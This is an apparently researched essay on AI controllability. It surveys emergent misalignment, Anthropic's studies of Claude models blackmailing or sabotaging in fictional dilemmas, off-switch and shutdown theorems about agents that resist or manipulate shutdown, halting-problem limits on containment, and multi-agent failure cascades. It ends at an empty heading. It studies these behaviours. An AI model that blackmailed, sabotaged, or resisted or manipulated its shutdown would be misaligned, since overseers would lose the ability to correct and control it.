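In a classic case from 2022, Langosco and colleagues described a video game agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran and jumped as skilfully as before, but it tended to ignore the coin and head for the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same score throughout training, so no one could have told from the scores which goal the agent had learned. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

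The evidence for goal misgeneralisation in modern agents is still limited. Uuk and colleagues, who looked only at systems up to mid-2025, rate it "weakly plausible", their term for cases where the supporting evidence has serious weaknesses.

There is better evidence that models can learn different lessons from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them to be aligned. Two models with the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. Someone who inspected only the fine-tuning examples could not have predicted the difference.

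Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was clearest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

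Betley and colleagues also ran two comparisons. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second comparison matters more because it shows that flawed code alone was not enough. A plausible reading is that the models learned something about the kind of assistant that slips flaws into people's programs without telling them, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which narrow training selects a harmful character that the model then plays across many subjects. This explanation fits with Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory of why AI assistants turn out human-like by default.

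Later experiments have reproduced the effect with other models and subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on a separate test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned an OpenAI model to give bad medical advice. Its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the 0.35 it lost on the medical test.

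Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, or 187, the California penal code's number for murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a company that screened them by reading them would have found nothing wrong.

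Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They could partly predict which questions these would be from the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning. They also varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but didn't find a convincing one. Developers may therefore be able to predict where some problems will appear, but they can't yet avoid them simply by training more carefully.

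### How far good training spreads

If bad lessons can spread this widely, good ones might too, and developers have tried hard to make that happen. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas that gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, the models, acting as agents, sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

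Kutasov and colleagues' diagnosis closely fits the argument about samples. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had used chat conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it left a gap when the model acted as an agent. They think that in such gaps the model reverts to what it learned in pre-training, which included a lot of science fiction about badly behaved machines. In one of the dilemmas, misconduct was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

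Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misconduct in three kinds of dilemma.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and the reasons for it | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
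| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% misconduct rate is surprisingly high. Every training example showed the model resisting almost exactly the temptation it faced in the test, yet it still misbehaved about two-thirds as often as before. Adding reasons helped far more. The advice conversations used about a twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of dilemmas and worked just as well, even though the person in them faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal here. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to match Anthropic's description of its values, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

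Training on cases like the test also made the test less informative. The training lowered the measured rate of misconduct but did not improve the model's results in separate, broader audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases before selling it, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A customer who looked only at the blackmail test would have considered the two models about equally safe. This is the best single piece of evidence for the argument's conclusion because it concerns a real product and comes from the product's own developer.

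Jagadeesh and colleagues got good conduct to spread further still. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests that others had designed for other purposes, by 9.1 percentage points on average. In a stricter version, where all the new conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of these, which measures whether the model cheats when given impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is the best possible.

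Another model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The gains therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from the subject matter. A score of 0.400 is still poor, though, and the broader version did significantly worse on three of the 53 tests. Training a model to be careful about medicines apparently works fairly well for making it more honest about code, but it doesn't make the model reliable.

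Other attempts have had much less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice of documents made little difference. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues used a similar method and found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning and even grew. This may be because their reinforcement learning also trained for harmlessness, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The models and documents also differed, and nobody has yet run an experiment to determine which difference explains the results.

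Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less and less about what it has learned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* blames the incentives in reinforcement learning. When tasks are hard to check, training can reward work that only looks successful, and Redwood Research says character training has not overcome this in practice.

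The experiments used different models, amounts of training and tests, so they don't show that bad behaviour spreads more easily than good behaviour. They do show that developers can't yet predict how far the effects of a particular piece of training will spread. A port authority that fine-tunes a model on its own records has the same problem with less expertise, and it will probably test the model only on port business.

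### What prompts and internal adjustments can reach

Because training is slow, it matters how far people can steer a model after training. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues framed this question in terms of control theory. They tested whether adding a short prompt to a Wikipedia passage could make a chosen token the model's most likely next output. When the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, prompts of at most ten tokens succeeded in over 97% of cases. Some short prompts made even the least likely token the most likely one.

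By engineering standards, that is a very controllable system, at least for one token at a time. Controlling a property of a whole text is harder, as the missed formality targets in *GenCtrl* showed. If a few well-chosen tokens can move the output almost anywhere, anyone who can add text to the model's input can use them, including a stranger whose message the port's agent reads.

People can also steer a model by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests this on the Llama model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice, pushing its activity in a direction that corresponded to honesty in the original model. Its honesty score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with one version of the method and 74.6% with another, well above the 56.3% it had before that training. But its rate of misaligned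 answers fell by less than half, from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively.

Ideally, a model would follow good directions and resist bad ones, and training can partly achieve this. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one given extra training, using prompts that told each to play either a careful or a harmful medical adviser. The harmful prompt cut the ordinary model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but cut the other model's score only from 0.455 to about 0.336. The careful prompt improved both models' scores by about 0.09. The extra training shifts some control from the prompt writer to the developer, which is fine as long as the developer has judged correctly which directions are harmful.

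### Understanding what people want

Generality also has a large advantage for steering, which the argument from unlisted situations tends to leave out. A harbour master can't usefully tell a narrow scheduling program to "go easy on the fishing boats during the festival", because the program has no variable for festivals. A general-purpose agent will probably work out that she wants fewer delays for small local boats over the weekend and, without being told, that she doesn't want a tanker to run aground for their sake.

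This weakens the premise about inference from samples. Before fine-tuning, a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about honesty, so it does not learn what "honest" means from a few thousand fine-tuning examples alone. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have, relies on this. It uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. The advice conversations, a few million tokens about other people's dilemmas, could hardly have improved how the model acted with tools unless it had connected the two through some more general idea of right conduct.

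Experience so far supports the optimists up to a point. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", though evhub remains very worried about future ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to fix ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But somebody had already described and built a test for each of these faults, so we can infer little from these results about faults that nobody has noticed.

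A model can also learn what people want, including its developer, without that knowledge governing everything it does. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that reasoned that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because its goal seemed more important. More data about the meaning of blackmail would not have helped. They also found that, even after training on Claude's values, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

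The same grasp of human concepts may also let bad lessons spread. A program that only knew about code could learn to write insecure code and nothing more, but a model that can recognise the kind of person who would hide a flaw in a customer's software has much more to generalise from. Generality therefore probably makes a system easier to steer in ordinary situations, where common sense is enough, but makes it harder to be sure how the system will behave in unusual ones. A narrow system tends to fail at the limits of its task, which its operators can see, whereas a general one can handle thousands of cases well and then fail in one that looked no different to them.

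An organisation can give up some generality to get better evidence. If the port authority limited its berth agent's input to a form with five yes-or-no fields, the agent could receive only 32 different forms, and 10,000 tests could try each about 312 times. That would come close to the kind of assurance engineers have for a crane. But the agent could no longer read a message from a captain whose cargo has started to smoke, so the harbour master would need someone awake to read it.

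## Whether full control is impossible in principle

A berth agent that can receive only 32 different forms is about as controllable as software can be, because the port can try every form. In the journal version of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) gives a tic-tac-toe program as a similar case, because anyone can check its source code and be sure of everything it will do. He argues that nobody will ever have this certainty about advanced AI. He deliberately takes the hardest case, a superintelligence (a system that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field) that keeps improving itself. He leaves easier cases, presumably including the agents a port can buy today, to later work.

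### Yampolskiy's case

Yampolskiy equates being in control with having the "final say in what the system does or doesn't do". People with full control could give a system any goal or moral code, remove a single ability such as driving, or keep its intelligence within a chosen range, say an IQ of 70 to 80. This standard is much stricter than reliably achieving one's goals.

His three main premises are that people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do, cannot fully understand its explanations, and cannot verify that it is safe.

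Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. If someone could predict its every decision, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which the definition rules out. The argument rules out only exact predictions. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that they will be legal and that the program will win. He accepts that people can still make statistical predictions that beat chance. Control doesn't require exact predictions, as the thermostat example shows.

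Yampolskiy argues that some decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so nobody could hold a full description of such a mind in their head. He is right about full descriptions, but control may not need one, as with jet engines. The limit matters more when the system writes the explanation itself, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and the reader can't easily tell whether the omission was important.

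The premise about verification is the strongest. A proof that a program is safe may contain a mistake. Even a sound proof covers only a mathematical description of the program, and nobody can completely describe the world in which the harm would happen. Each new version of the code would also need a new proof, and a self-improving system keeps producing new versions. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out a later form of Yampolskiy's argument, which compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. A self-modifying system could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where a proof about the original program would not cover them.

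Yampolskiy concludes that safety work can make AI safer but never completely safe. He thinks this is not enough when a failure could end humanity, because then "there is no such thing as partial safety".

This conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. But if the risk started at 1% and halved each year, the total would stay below 2% over any length of time. The annual risk would never reach zero in either case. The total depends on how fast the annual risk falls, and the premises set no limit on that. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of.

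### Why no program can detect all harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021) uses the halting problem to prove mathematically that one kind of verification is impossible. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, with a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, and even a small program can run for a very long time first. One machine with just six internal states, found in 2010, runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops.

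The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm does harm if T stops on I, and does none if T runs forever.
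5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops on I, without anyone having to run HaltHarm.
6. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy would need a procedure that decides whether any given program would do harm. No such procedure can exist, because it could be used to solve the halting problem. Given a program that runs a harmless computation and does harm only if that computation finishes, the procedure would have to determine whether the computation ever finishes, which no algorithm can do in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including ones like this, and conclude that nobody could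 contain it in this sense.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct way to defeat a checker. Someone could write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. The program then misbehaves if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way. This is a case of Rice's theorem, which applies to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

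### Refusing what nobody can check

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every program. A port authority could approve only programs that come with a proof of safety. If the proofs were sound, it would never approve a harmful program. It would refuse some harmless ones, but the theorem implies that any checker this safe must do so. Under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of containment, because a containment strategy must let every harmless program run. The theorem therefore shows that guaranteeing safety requires giving up some usefulness, but not that it is impossible.

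Melo and colleagues propose building systems from a few components that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. Engineers could build infinitely many systems this way, all provably aligned with the stated rule. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling. But they think this approach is useless for a superintelligence, which would have to take in the state of the world and help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but that is a judgment about what restricted systems can do, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

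Yampolskiy accepts the objection in theory but doubts that it will matter in practice. He notes that a top machine learning conference may draw 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. This estimate is crude and concerns who builds AI rather than what is possible. Leading developers now do a lot of safety training, but they still train their models first and test them afterwards, rather than assembling them from proven parts, so a port that buys one of these models is buying a system outside the checkable class.

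A typical trained neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always finishes and the halting problem does not arise. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. For a message of 125 characters at eight bits each, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹ inputs, far too many to check in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest checking whole regions of inputs at once, since many networks behave linearly within each region, but large networks have far too many regions for this as well.

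They also suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any that fails with a safe default. This is much more practical because nobody has to consider all possible inputs. For example, a filter could compare each berth's depth with the ship's draught and leave the ship at anchor if the water is too shallow. It would work however badly the agent planned, as long as the depths were right. But no one knows how to write a rule that reliably detects misleading messages to a captain.

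Agents bring the halting problem back because they call the model in a loop that may never end. Limiting the number of steps solves this, but a filter that checks one action at a time can still miss a harmful combination. For example, fifty ship movements might each be harmless but together block the channel. To catch this, the filter would have to check the state of the whole harbour, and the rule for that is harder to write.

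A real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem does not strictly apply to it. But even one megabit of memory allows about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, too many for any checker to go through. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the impossibility to the class of all finite machines, proving that no algorithm can certify highly capable general systems infallibly, completely and tractably. A port that refuses whatever it can't check gives up completeness but can still be infallible and tractable.

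Melo and colleagues gave the journal version of their paper a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). In their 2024 text, they state more carefully that guaranteed halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned but does not make the system aligned.

### The off-switch game

The ability to stop an AI system matters a great deal if nobody can fully check the system in advance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that can disable its own off switch has a reason not to. In the paper's model, the machine tries to do what is best for a human overseer but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the overseer decide whether to switch it off.

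Suppose the port's traffic agent plans to bring a tanker in ahead of a storm. It estimates that the plan is worth +10 to the port with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the plan if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent does best to defer because she knows whether the plan is good and it does not.

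Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e, which falls to zero at e = 3/7, about 43%. If she errs more often than that, the agent does better to switch itself off, which is safe but means the port loses a good plan.

The result is more worrying if the agent is more confident. If the plan is good with probability 0.8, acting at once is worth +4, so the agent should compare deferring with acting rather than with switching off. In general, suppose the plan is good with probability p and the overseer errs with probability e. Compared with acting, deferring avoids a loss of 20 whenever she stops a bad plan and forgoes a gain of 10 whenever she stops a good one. Deferring is therefore better when 20(1 − p)(1 − e) > 10pe.

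| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate at which deferring stops being best | Best choice above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switch off |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% | Act |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Act |

A machine that is certain of its plan's value learns nothing from a human overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a machine gains nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer and loses by deferring to one who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in a version where the human first communicates preferences to the machine. If the human is fallible, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

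A machine is sometimes right to ignore its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a machine that overestimates its own judgment, or underestimates its overseer's, will also ignore an adult overseer. Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then know too little to be useful.

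The game also assumes that the machine can learn about its plan only from the overseer's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn more from it, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a version in which each side knows things the other doesn't, and finds that giving either side more information can make the machine defer less.

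### Theorems about shutdown

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even at a cost to themselves.

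In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it favours higher chances of better outcomes, and that it plans ahead by working out what it would do later. He also assumes that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what follows one.

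*The Shutdown Problem* also shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the shutdown button. For example, suppose an agent earns one point a day and values each day at 90% of the day before. Staying on is then worth 10 points in total. If being switched off is worth nothing, reducing the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% is worth 4 points. For an agent that values each day at 99% of the day before, the same reduction is worth 40 points. This is awkward for developers, who want agents that can work patiently on long tasks.

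In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI agent might likewise prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once asked. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes may also care whether it defied a request, even if the results would be the same. This would violate Thornley's assumption about interference.

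This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem shows AI systems will resist shutdown. It is less reassuring about systems that are confident in their own judgment, because a shutdown request is useful evidence only if the agent thinks the person making it is competent. Thornley argues that developers will find it hard to make agents that always do what people want, or to train them to be averse to tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe.

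Thorstad also criticises a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. It concerns an agent that can either shut down or move on to states it never met in training, some of which it can keep returning to. The theorem assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. If a set favours shutting down, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of these recurring states gives another set that fits the training. If the agent is patient enough, this new set favours staying on. When there are many recurring states, most possible reward sets therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

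Thorstad objects that training does shape behaviour in new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. The experiments with Claude support him, since training on advice about other people's dilemmas changed how the model behaved with tools. But the effects carried over unevenly, so an agent that complies with shutdown requests in training may not comply with them everywhere else.

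Another response is to build agents that are indifferent to how long they run. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Thornley's first theorem doesn't apply to these agents because they have no preference between carrying on and shutting down. In small simulated worlds, the agents learned to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in each. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for agents that leave some options unranked, using a version of the game in which the human's message includes a shutdown instruction.

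Thorstad points out that this indifference makes an agent perform worse. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two, an agent that chooses evenly between them averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets two. If the long run yielded 100 coins, the indifferent agent would average 50.5 instead of 100. A port would be unlikely to want an agent that was indifferent between finishing a rescue and stopping halfway.

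### What carries over to real systems

None of these results shows that today's AI systems are uncontrollable. The halting argument is about whether a checker can be right about every program, not how often a particular system fails. A system that fails once in a billion uses and one that fails once in ten both fall short of full control, but a port could work with only the first. The argument does give buyers good reason to distrust any vendor that claims its tool can determine the safety of every AI system.

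The off-switch and shutdown results concern idealised agents with well-defined preferences. Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, and nobody knows how closely its behaviour matches that of an agent with one. The machine described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defers because its designers made human benefit its goal. Developers of language models have to instil a similar goal through training, and they can't inspect the result. Thorstad accepts that some current models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but notes that nothing catastrophic was at stake in those experiments.

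A harbour master who has nine seconds to review each of an AI agent's plans will make more mistakes than one who has ten minutes. If the agent considers how reliable a harbour master's judgment is, her mistakes give it a reason to rely on its own. Better oversight therefore catches more bad plans and gives the agent more reason to defer to her decisions.

The off-switch game also gives the machine access to its own switch, but a port can withhold that access from its agent. If the scaffolding controls the switch and the agent has no permission to change the scaffolding, the agent's preferences about shutdown matter much less. The port would still have to prevent the agent from getting around this restriction by using another program that has that permission or by persuading someone in the control room.

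## Why interconnection makes behaviour harder to steer

A port can keep its traffic agent away from the off switch only if it knows every other program the agent can reach. This gets harder with each system the port adds. Three agents form three pairs whose members could affect each other, and twenty form 190. Testing each agent on its own doesn't cover any of these interactions.

### Four kinds of connection

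Agents exchange messages, for example when the berth agent tells the tug agent that a tanker is running two hours late. Systems also share tools or data, so two agents that book pilots from the same roster can interfere with each other without exchanging messages. Deployments of the same model are linked too. A port in Chile and a hospital in Norway may have no other connection but share a fault from the model's training. Finally, human organisations depend on the same services as AI systems. A customs office that uses no AI may still have to close when the port's cloud provider fails.

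The port can block messages between its own agents and give each one a separate roster, but it usually can't find out who else runs the same model or which of its suppliers rent from the same cloud company.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fight (conflict), and agents that ought to compete may cooperate (collusion). The paper also lists seven risk factors, including network effects, where a small change in one part of a network changes the behaviour of the whole. It predicts that AI will make networks faster, larger because software is easy to copy, and denser because a general-purpose agent can interact with almost anything that accepts text.

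### Accidents that no single part causes

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however good their parts are. The first is interactive complexity, which means the parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means a failure spreads from one part to another before anyone can step in.

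Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open but appeared closed to the control room, because the indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators believed the system had plenty of water and cut back the emergency cooling.

A system is easier to manage when it is only complex or only tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can take days to fix a timetabling error. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators know what to watch. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, its operators need time to work out what is happening but don't have it. General-purpose agents probably make a port both more complex and more tightly coupled, since they can interact with nearly everything and act within seconds.

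Perrow's theory gives no threshold for too much complexity. Its critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to meet both of its conditions but have few serious accidents. The theory is more useful as a warning than as a way to find the fault in a particular port.

Engineers have a more practical method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which builds on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats an accident as a failure of control: something should have kept the system within safe limits and did not. The analysis has four steps:

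1. List the losses to prevent, such as a collision, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two ships on crossing courses in the channel.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, consider four ways it could be unsafe. It could be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

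Suppose the berth agent schedules a tanker ten minutes earlier because a berth is free. The tug agent, whose copy of the schedule is fifteen minutes old, releases a ferry into the channel. Both agents did what their makers intended, so checking each one separately would reveal no fault. An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would identify the problem in step three, as a correct command given at the wrong time, and trace it to slow feedback in step four.

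*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to list ways a person could lose control of a system that contains AI. The person may act too slowly, depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or misunderstand its goals. Overestimating or underestimating the AI's abilities can lead to loss of control. The AI may also ignore a command because obeying it would break a safety limit that the person had overlooked.

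Barrett and colleagues then tried their list on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chats. Many of the entries applied, so the list is usable, but this doesn't show that it would catch real accidents. They also left out interactions between AI agents and between separate AI systems. STPA was designed to analyse interactions, so this is more a limit of their study than of the method. But a port can only apply STPA to the connections it knows about, because the second step is to draw the control structure.

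### When failures multiply

The simplest model of a cascade needs only two numbers. Suppose each failed system can affect k others, and each of those fails with probability p. One failure then causes kp more on average, those cause (kp)² in the next round, and so on. Counting the original failure, the expected total is

1 + kp + (kp)² + (kp)³ + … = 1/(1 − kp),

provided that kp is below 1. With k = 4 and p = 0.20, the expected total is 5. With p = 0.24 it is 25. A port that could only estimate p to within a few percentage points could not tell these cases apart.

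At p = 0.30, each failure causes 1.2 more on average, so the sum has no limit and the cascade can run forever in the model. About 60% of such cascades still die out by chance, so a port might see several incidents end early and wrongly conclude that its network was safe. Removing one link per system would lower this average, kp, to 0.9 and the expected total to 10 failures.

The model assumes that every failure reaches systems that are still working, that p never changes, and that nobody repairs anything. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured a real cascade among six agents, all copies of grok-4.3. Across 36 invented puzzles, they planted a false claim in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. A neighbour adopted the claim a third of the time, however many links the agents had. The first error therefore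 caused an average of 0.667 further errors with two links per agent, 1.333 with four, and 1.667 with five.

Four links were enough to put kp above 1, but in the 12 puzzles that Niu and colleagues followed to the end, the claim reached an average of only 33% of the other agents with four or five links, compared with 20% with two. A cascade in a group of six soon runs out of agents that haven't heard the claim, whereas a model used by thousands of organisations gives it many more agents to reach.

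Niu and colleagues also prove that adding links does not change the threshold if each sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its recipients. A harbour master who makes ten phone calls a day spreads no more errors by calling ten people once than by calling five people twice. The result is less reassuring for AI agents, which can copy one message to a hundred recipients with almost no effort.

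Agents may also be much more likely to adopt bad behaviour than to start it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 20 scenarios. The agents did something harmful in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases where they took over work from another agent that had apparently begun the harmful behaviour. In the simple model, if p were 0.40, three contacts would be enough to pass the threshold. But Wu and colleagues produced the bad examples artificially and did not show a cascade that ran by itself, so their figures can't simply be used as values of p.

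The assumption that p stays constant is also doubtful. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), the chance that an agent adopted a claim followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply once enough social pressure had built up. Beliefs were also harder to remove than to prevent. If a port cut its links back to their earlier number after a false belief had spread, the belief might therefore remain.

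Information can also decay without any agent clearly failing. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so it lost on average about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step. A loss that small would have been hard to notice by checking a single rewrite.

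### Cascades of self-defence

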